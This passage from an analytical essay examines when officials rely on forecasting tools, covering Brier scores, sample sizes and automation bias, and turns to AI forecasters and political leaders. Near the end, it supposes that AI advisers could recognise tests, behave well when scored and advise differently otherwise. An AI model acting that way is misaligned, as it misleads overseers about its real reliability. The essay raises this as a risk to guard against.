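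A verifiable outcome is one that people can settle clearly, soon and independently of the decision the forecast informed.

The fifth property is a baseline, because a tool can be well calibrated without having any skill. Dawid's example is a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. Suppose it rains on 30% of days overall, but on 50% of days that follow a wet day and about 21% of days that follow a dry one. A forecaster who always says 30% has an average Brier score of 0.210. One who says 50% after a wet day and 21% after a dry one scores 0.193. Both are well calibrated, and only the comparison shows that the second has any skill, with a score about 8% better than the first's. It follows from Dawid's analysis that checking only the days after rain would also expose the first forecaster, who still says 30% although it rains on half of those days.

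### How many forecasts it takes to see a difference

An improvement of 0.017 in the Brier score is real but easy to miss, because luck changes the scores by much more than that from day to day. Comparing two forecasters therefore requires many forecasts, and the number needed can be calculated.

Score both forecasters on the same events and take the difference between their Brier scores each time. Let d be the true average difference and s the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how much they vary from one event to the next. Over n independent events, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n. With the usual two-sided 5% test, the observed average must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as more than luck. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, making 2.80 in total:

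d = 2.80 × s/√n

Solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × (s/d)²

If s is 0.15 and d is 0.02, n is 7.84 × 56.25 = 441. For the two rain forecasters above, s is about 0.125 and d is about 0.017, so n is roughly 420.

A weather service that forecasts once a day would collect 441 results in about 15 months. An intelligence agency that learns the outcomes of 50 forecasts a year would need nearly nine years, and most of the people who started the comparison would probably have left by then. If the developers replaced the tool every couple of years, the agency would never collect that many results on any one version.

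Large differences show up much sooner. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm beat the intelligence agencies' classified market by about 0.08. With the same s of 0.15, detecting a gap that size takes 28 questions. Even if the differences varied twice as much, it would take 110, and the study used 139. So an agency whose questions come up rarely can still find out that one method is much better than another, but it can't detect moderate improvements or a good tool getting slightly worse.

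The formula assumes independent events, but errors in forecasts of the same storm, for example, are usually related. Suppose the forecasts come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r. The number needed then rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

The National Hurricane Center's 48-hour comparison with Google DeepMind's model in 2025 used 135 forecasts from about a dozen storms, or about 11 per storm. If r, the correlation between forecasts for the same storm, was 0.5, it would take six of these forecasts to provide as much information as one independent forecast. The 135 forecasts would then be equivalent to only about 22 independent ones, and a comparison that needs 441 independent forecasts would need over 2,600 like these. The true value of r may well be lower, but it would have to be close to zero to have little effect.

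The same problem affects the intelligence tournament's daily scores. Each method received roughly 20,000 scores in the first two years, but these came from only 199 outcomes, some of which arose from the same crisis.

Small differences matter here because they are typical of the fields where formulas help most. In these fields, formulas are still often wrong, but less often than people. In the pooled analysis of 136 studies that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas do better than people when the clues are weak, because formulas detect faint patterns and apply them consistently, whereas a person given the same file twice may reach two different conclusions.

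Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable. When outcomes are hard to predict, a formula may outperform an official by a useful margin, but the official will still see it fail often. The official is unlikely to notice the formula's advantage from personal experience, because detecting it requires comparing hundreds of results.

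### Comparing the four settings

| | Pretrial courts | Child welfare | Intelligence forecasts | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 11,000 cases a year in one large city | About 15,000 decisions a year in Allegheny County | About 100 questions a year in the tournament | Several forecasts a day for each place |
| Delay | Until the case ends | Up to two years | About 100 days | Hours to days |
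| Clear resolution | Good for missed court dates, worse for crime | Good for removals, poor for harm | Good, because organisers chose questions that were | Good |
| Independence | Poor | Poor | Mostly good | Good |
| Baseline | Seldom reported | Decisions before the tool | Simple average of untrained forecasters | Simple statistical forecasts, and decades of human ones |
| Observed reliance | Modest, and falling over time in two states | Partial | Very little | Heavy |

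Three of the four columns fit the explanation. Weather forecasts do well on all five properties, and forecasters rely on them most. Pretrial and child-welfare scores do badly on independence, and officials rely on them only in part. The intelligence column doesn't fit, because intelligence forecasts came second only to weather on most of the properties but had the least influence.

Even without that exception, four settings would be weak evidence. Weather forecasting differs from bail in many other ways. Weather models rest on well-understood physics, nobody accuses them of racial bias, and a forecaster's whole job is to be accurate, whereas a judge may also be thinking about punishment or press coverage. Any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

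Reliance on forecasts could also lead to checking, since an organisation that depends on a forecast has good reason to pay for checking it. That can't fully explain the link, because the Weather Bureau was scoring forecasts before it had any computer forecasts to rely on. Changes within weather forecasting are also better evidence than the comparison between settings, because they involve the same profession. Over time, weather forecasters' reliance on computer models roughly followed the models' accuracy.

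### Epidemic forecasts

Epidemic forecasting at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) falls somewhere between weather forecasting and intelligence analysis. Since 2013 the agency has invited outside teams to submit weekly forecasts of the flu season. From 2020 it also published Covid-19 forecasts that combined the work of dozens of teams.

Most of these forecasts looked no more than four weeks ahead, so they could be checked quickly. They could also be compared with simple baselines, such as the average of past flu seasons or the assumption that next week's Covid count would be the same as this week's. But the counts changed as late reports came in, so the outcomes were less clear than a rain gauge reading. A team's flu forecasts for 50 states in one week were not 50 independent tests, because the same wave was passing through all of them. And if a forecast of a surge persuaded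 people to stay at home, the surge might be smaller and the forecast would look wrong.

During the pandemic, the CDC stopped displaying forecasts of reported cases two to four weeks ahead after finding that the actual numbers too often fell outside the predicted ranges. It said it would not show these forecasts again until their performance had improved for a sustained period. It kept publishing forecasts of deaths, which had been more dependable. This is close to a model of warranted trust, because the agency withdrew its support when accuracy fell, and only from the forecasts that had got worse.

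That decision was about publishing, though, and doesn't show that a hospital postponed operations or a governor closed schools because of a forecast. Officials could easily have cited the forecasts to support decisions they had already made. As with the intelligence agencies' market, it is much easier to find out how accurate the forecasts were than what anyone did because of them.

### Good scores that changed nothing, and obedience without scores

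Courts produce thousands of outcomes a year and judges still override risk scores, which shows that frequent outcomes alone do little to build trust. This doesn't refute the explanation that checkable outcomes build trust, because courts do badly on independence and baselines.

The classified prediction market is harder to reconcile with the idea that feedback builds trust. Analysts hardly ever cited it, although researchers had scored its forecasts. Analysts might not have known its record, and an unknown record can't earn trust, but the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed more often blamed bureaucratic politics and policymakers' lack of interest. So feedback isn't enough to make people rely on forecasts.

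It isn't necessary either, since Spanish police and Polish clerks followed largely unchecked tools, probably because of defaults, workload and fear of blame.

Feedback seems to affect whether trust is warranted more than how much people trust. When a tool becomes less accurate, people can respond by relying on it less only if someone notices the decline. If VioGén's formula had become much worse one year, officers would have seen no sign of it in their routine work. The Hurricane Center would know by the end of the season if its forecasts had become much worse.

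Even here, feedback about outcomes has substitutes. Allegheny County's call screeners, for example, could compensate for many faulty scores because they had the family's records, but this works only for errors that are visible in a single file. An agency can also test a tool on old cases before anyone uses it, but that won't reveal whether the tool has got worse since the test. The software fault behind Allegheny's wrong scores lasted about two and a half years, which shows the limits of both substitutes.

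### Who has to see the results

In the mid-Atlantic bail study, each judge handled about 610 cases in three and a half years, more than the 441 in the earlier calculation, so in principle a judge could have learned something from them. But defendants went before whichever judge was on duty, so someone who was arrested again would usually face a different judge from the one who had released them. Most of the feedback in the court's database therefore never reached the judge who had made the decision.

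One remedy would be to send all judges a regular report on the people they had released and what the tool had predicted for them. This would be cheap, but it might help less than hoped. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and predicted how they would do. The training school later sent back statistics showing that his predictions were almost worthless. He recalls in Kahneman and Klein that he felt just as sure, at each new interview, that he understood the candidate.

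Experienced weather forecasters also had trouble learning from feedback how much to rely on a computer. In the winter of 1972–73, Murphy and Winkler asked 15 of them, nine in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle, to give a probability of rain, look at the computer's probability and then give a final one. The computer was slightly more accurate than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly less accurate in Seattle. If the forecasters had learned this, those in Great Falls should have moved further towards the computer's probability, but they moved 18% of the way on average, compared with 20% in Seattle.

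The experiment probably understates how much forecasters relied on the computer, because the rules required them to look at it last, after they had taken in everything else. The computer method also didn't yet handle mountains well, which gave both offices a reason to be wary. And the differences in accuracy were so small that it would take hundreds of forecasts to detect them. But the forecasters were among the best-calibrated people anyone had studied, and outcomes arrived every day. Even so, the averages show no sign that they gave the computer more weight where it deserved more.

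Leaving people to learn from their own experience carries another risk, which Hogarth and colleagues call the "hot stove" effect. A manager who tries a new process and gets a bad result may drop it and never see the good results that would have followed. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and each of 100 officials gives it up for good the first time it is wrong. After five cases, only about 33 of them will still be using it (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If each official is right only 70% of the time without the tool, the other 67 were wrong to give it up, but they will not learn this from their own experience.

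An institution can avoid this by continuing to record what the tool would have advised, whether or not anyone follows the advice. The joint weather unit did so from 1955, when it ran a bad model twice a day. An individual official can't easily keep such a record alone. An institution can also pool results from many officials, so it might gather 441 cases in a month, which would take one screener years.

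The person who decides does not always have to see the feedback. An emergency manager, for example, can rely on a forecaster who has checked earlier forecasts against what happened. Kahneman and Klein agreed that people must keep monitoring any algorithm that replaces human judgement, in case it fails or conditions change, and warned that people grow less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. A weather service addresses this by paying someone to verify its forecasts routinely after every storm. A court or a child-welfare office could do the same for the outcomes it can see, but it would have to estimate the rest. It would also need someone with the authority to change or withdraw the tool when the results were bad.

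## Whether the record predicts how leaders would treat AI advice

A prime minister with a highly accurate AI adviser might ignore it, as American intelligence analysts mostly ignored their prediction market. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Officials have often failed to use accurate tools.
2. Advice from highly capable AI would resemble those tools in the ways that mattered.
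3. Political leaders would behave like those officials.

If all three are true, accuracy alone will not make leaders heed AI advice.

The first premise is true of the intelligence agencies and of most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study, but not of weather forecasters. It only has to be true often for the argument to work, so the other two premises matter more.

Leaders might follow AI advice closely because it is quick or protects them from blame, rather than because it is accurate. Spanish police officers seem to follow their risk tool for such reasons. Showing that AI is more persuasive than a risk score would therefore ease the worry that leaders will ignore it, but not the worry that their trust will have little to do with how good it is.

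### How accurate AI forecasters were in 2026

Forecasting offers some of the best evidence on whether AI advice is accurate, because researchers can score AI systems and people on the same kinds of question. In one benchmark, ForecastBench, software generates some of the questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, which require more judgement.

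In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

A test with too few questions can fail to find a real difference, so "indistinguishable" doesn't mean "equal". The superforecasters had also last given forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

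Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity, though it has an obvious interest in doing so because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. A system that copies a good market will be about as accurate as the market, but it will be little help with the many questions leaders face that have no market. The company's objection is reasonable and easy to test by withholding the prices.

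The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running regular contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero would mean the two did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
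| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions like these. Most of these systems are specialised and built on general models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them.

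### Whether AI advice resembles a risk score

A leader can question an AI adviser for as long as she likes, while a bail judge who gets a risk score of 4 out of 6 can't ask what would have made it a 3.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a commercial AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, people may not bother to use a nasal spray against a mild illness, and the country doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real fall would be hard to prove. It also suggested easier targets to ask about and cited 212 sources.

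de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that this could make forecasting useful to everyone. A probability for one outcome suits researchers who study accuracy, but someone with a decision to make also needs to know why the outcome is likely, what would change that, and how the alternatives compare. Human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive to answer all of this. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week. For one forecast, an AI agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. (De Neufville works with the company that makes it. A year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.)

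This is a good objection to the second premise. Some officials ignored the intelligence agencies' forecasts because the forecasts came without reasons or answered questions somebody else had chosen. An AI adviser can give its reasons and answer the leader's own questions. It also takes much less work, since a leader doesn't need to recruit thousands of forecasters and keep them interested.

But other obstacles had nothing to do with the form of the advice. An analyst who gained nothing by citing a prediction market might also gain nothing by citing an AI system, even if the system gave good explanations. Even Alexander, an enthusiast for AI forecasting, says politicians are hard to convince. He thinks people working on AI safety would be quicker to use the forecasts in their own policy and funding decisions. Hurricane forecasters relied on an AI model that gave no reasons, so explanations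 may matter less than de Neufville thinks when people can see that a tool works.

Explanations will probably make leaders more willing to use AI advice, but they won't necessarily make their trust more warranted, since few leaders will check 212 sources. An explanation helps someone catch a mistake only if they know something that conflicts with it, as child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did when a family's file didn't fit the score. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made people check the advice themselves.

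Being able to ask again also creates a problem that a risk score mostly avoids. Suppose a minister wants to hear that a policy will work, and each way of phrasing the question has an independent 30% chance of producing that answer. After five attempts, the chance that at least one answer suits the minister is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83%

The minister can then show colleagues the favourable answer and cite the adviser's excellent record. But that record comes from forecasts that nobody picked for being welcome, so it doesn't apply to this answer. A government could deal with this by agreeing on the wording of the question in advance and keeping every answer.

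An AI adviser also covers far more subjects than a risk score does. The Public Safety Assessment makes the same few predictions for every defendant, so its past results are direct evidence of how well it will predict the next case. A leader might ask an AI adviser about an election and then about a vaccine, and a good record on elections may be little evidence that its advice on vaccines is sound.

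### Whether leaders would behave like officials

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people rely on AI advice in national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

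People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that people who learn more come to understand its limits. The rates fit that explanation, but they include good changes as well as bad ones, so they don't show whether people relied on AI too much.

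The researchers also told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. People who already trusted AI more than average were much more likely to follow the algorithm if they heard it was well tested. The description made little difference to people who trusted AI less. If leaders are similar, publishing an AI adviser's record may mostly persuade those already inclined to use it.

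It is doubtful that leaders would treat AI advice as the public does. Horowitz and Kahn defended studying the public partly by noting that fairly junior military staff, not elites in the White House, identify aircraft. That is reasonable, but it also makes the experiment weak evidence about presidents.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. On the easier questions, where a careful participant could work out the right answer, the cadets changed their answers to match incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Among trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

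Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their aversion to algorithms, because it seems to count trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet answered five easier questions, and about four in nine came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials. The published percentages are based on 516, so they seem to include trials where the two agreed. If the advice was correct in half of them, about 258 trials had correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. Many of those first answers were probably right already, since cadets had answered 77% of the practice questions correctly.

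The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The advice was equally likely to be correct however the adviser was described, so the cadets were responding to an unsupported claim about testing. Their trust looks warranted only because they gave more weight to the adviser with the better credentials. An agency that believes a vendor's claims without checking them makes the same mistake.

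The comparison with the public has weaknesses too. Members of the public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets were better at the practice task. Even if West Point's training explains the difference, few political leaders have had it.

Kahn and colleagues also describe how the American military uses AI in practice. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Before 2026, one army unit used it to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to get.

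This is rapid adoption for decisions about whom to kill. It doesn't prove that officers rely on the system too much, because speed and staffing figures don't measure how often the system was wrong or officers rejected its output. But if 20 people do the work of 2,000, each has much less time to question a recommendation. Heavy workloads were one reason Spanish and Polish officials went along with their tools.

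People may also check a very accurate system less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people followed bad automated advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that is true of highly capable AI, leaders might start by ignoring it and later trust it too much.

Militaries have made fatal mistakes both by rejecting correct machine output and by relying on faulty output. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say that routinely relying on the automated settings made these accidents more likely.

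Political leaders are freer to reject a recommendation than most of the officials in these cases. A head of government doesn't need a supervisor's permission and seldom has to record a reason. In that respect leaders are more like Kentucky's judges, who often ignored the default, than Polish job-centre clerks, who almost never did.

But leaders depend on staff, as do the local chief executives who approve evacuation warnings with few or no questions. If a prime minister's staff use AI to write a briefing, she may rely on AI without using it herself. The staff may be busy, junior and worried about contradicting a tool that their department has approved. So the third premise could be true of leaders' advisers even if it is false of leaders. A researcher who counted only how often leaders accepted or rejected AI advice would miss this reliance.

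### From short questions to long ones

A leader who looks up an AI adviser's record before trusting it will find mostly short-term forecasts. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, all of which closed between January and May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark could score only a fraction of its questions so far, mostly those with the earliest deadlines.

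On Alexander's question about colds, one AI forecaster gave 7%, another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement makes a careless mistake less likely, but all three could share a wrong assumption about medical progress, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

It is still reasonable to give the short record some weight. A forecaster who has learned to start from base rates and avoid overconfidence will probably do the same on longer questions. Leaders also rarely have a perfect adviser to turn to instead. Ignoring an AI system because its record is too short is no more careful if the leader then asks a human expert with no scored record.

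However, forecasters with good records on one kind of question have often done worse on a new kind. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in AI. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated that progress most, along with the general public. AI specialists did better but also underestimated it.

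Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, describes the reverse. Daniel Kokotajlo's technical predictions about AI in his essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, but his predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo argues that extending a trend on a graph works much better for computing power than for politics. Neither case tests AI forecasters directly, but both are reasons not to treat forecasting skill as one general ability.

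A good average can also hide mistakes on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An official who saw only the overall result could trust the platforms too much in those areas.

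Policy advice is harder still because it depends on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one thing if another happens. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

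Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a leader about what a policy would cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already weak before an election. If it is weak, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning, and the chance of a recession next year is 70%. If it is strong, those chances are 40% and 20%. The election result itself has no effect on the economy. The chance of a recession if the opposition wins is

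(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.53

while the same calculation gives 0.33 if the opposition loses. A forecaster who gave 53% and 33% would be perfectly calibrated, but a voter who concluded that the opposition causes recessions would be wrong.

One remedy is to forecast many combinations of events, so that the comparison holds things like the state of the economy constant. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but not for an AI system. Checking the forecasts is harder. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This can show whether an AI system understands cause and effect in the game, but researchers can't replay real foreign policy decisions in the same way.

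AI advisers may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which a weather model can't do. An AI system can't use this to cheat on a question about next month if nobody knows the answer yet, so its forecasting scores may still reflect its real skill. But it could forecast carefully when it expects to be scored and give different advice when it doesn't. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and that several of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening.

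### An AI adviser recommends a treaty

A hypothetical AI adviser has made 2,000 forecasts, all scored within six months. Its average Brier score is 0.12, compared with 0.20 for a simple baseline, so its skill score is 40%. It advises a government to sign a treaty limiting missiles near a disputed border. It estimates that the chance of war over the next ten years is 10% without the treaty and 4% with it.

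Luck can't explain the adviser's past success. If the differences between its scores and the baseline's have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15 / √2000, or about 0.003. The adviser's advantage of 0.08 is more than 20 times as large. Even if many of the 2,000 questions were related, so that together they gave only as much information as 200 independent ones, the advantage would still be more than seven times the standard error. The government has good reason to rely on the adviser for similar short-term questions, such as whether the neighbouring country's parliament will ratify the treaty by June.

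The decision to sign depends on something else, which is whether the treaty would really reduce the risk of war by six percentage points. Suppose researchers tried to check this by counting wars among countries that signed such treaties and similar countries that did not. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test, the number of cases they would need in each group is about

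7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.06² = 280

They would have to follow all 560 cases for ten years. No adviser, human or AI, is likely to have a record like that, and this government will see only one of the two futures.

Small errors can also compound over ten years. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 97% chance each year that both countries will keep to the treaty. The chance that it lasts ten years is then 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. If the true yearly chance is 94%, the ten-year chance is only 54%. But this error worsens the expected Brier score of each yearly forecast by only 0.03², or 0.0009, so the adviser could make it regularly and still have an excellent record.

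The recommendation also involves a judgement about what the country should give up. If the government thinks that what it would give up by signing the treaty is 3% as bad as a war, signing is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of war by more than three percentage points. The adviser estimates a reduction of six points, which is enough. But the government can't use the adviser's forecasting record to check whether 3% is the right figure.

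So the government should examine the reasoning behind the ten-year estimates rather than trust them because of the adviser's 2,000 successful forecasts. It could ask the adviser what should happen early on if the treaty is working, such as inspectors visiting the first bases within six months, and score those predictions. It could also negotiate a review after two years, when it would know how many had come true. If the treaty has no review or exit clause, and the first two years would look much the same whether it was working or failing, the 2,000 forecasts are only a small part of the case for signing.
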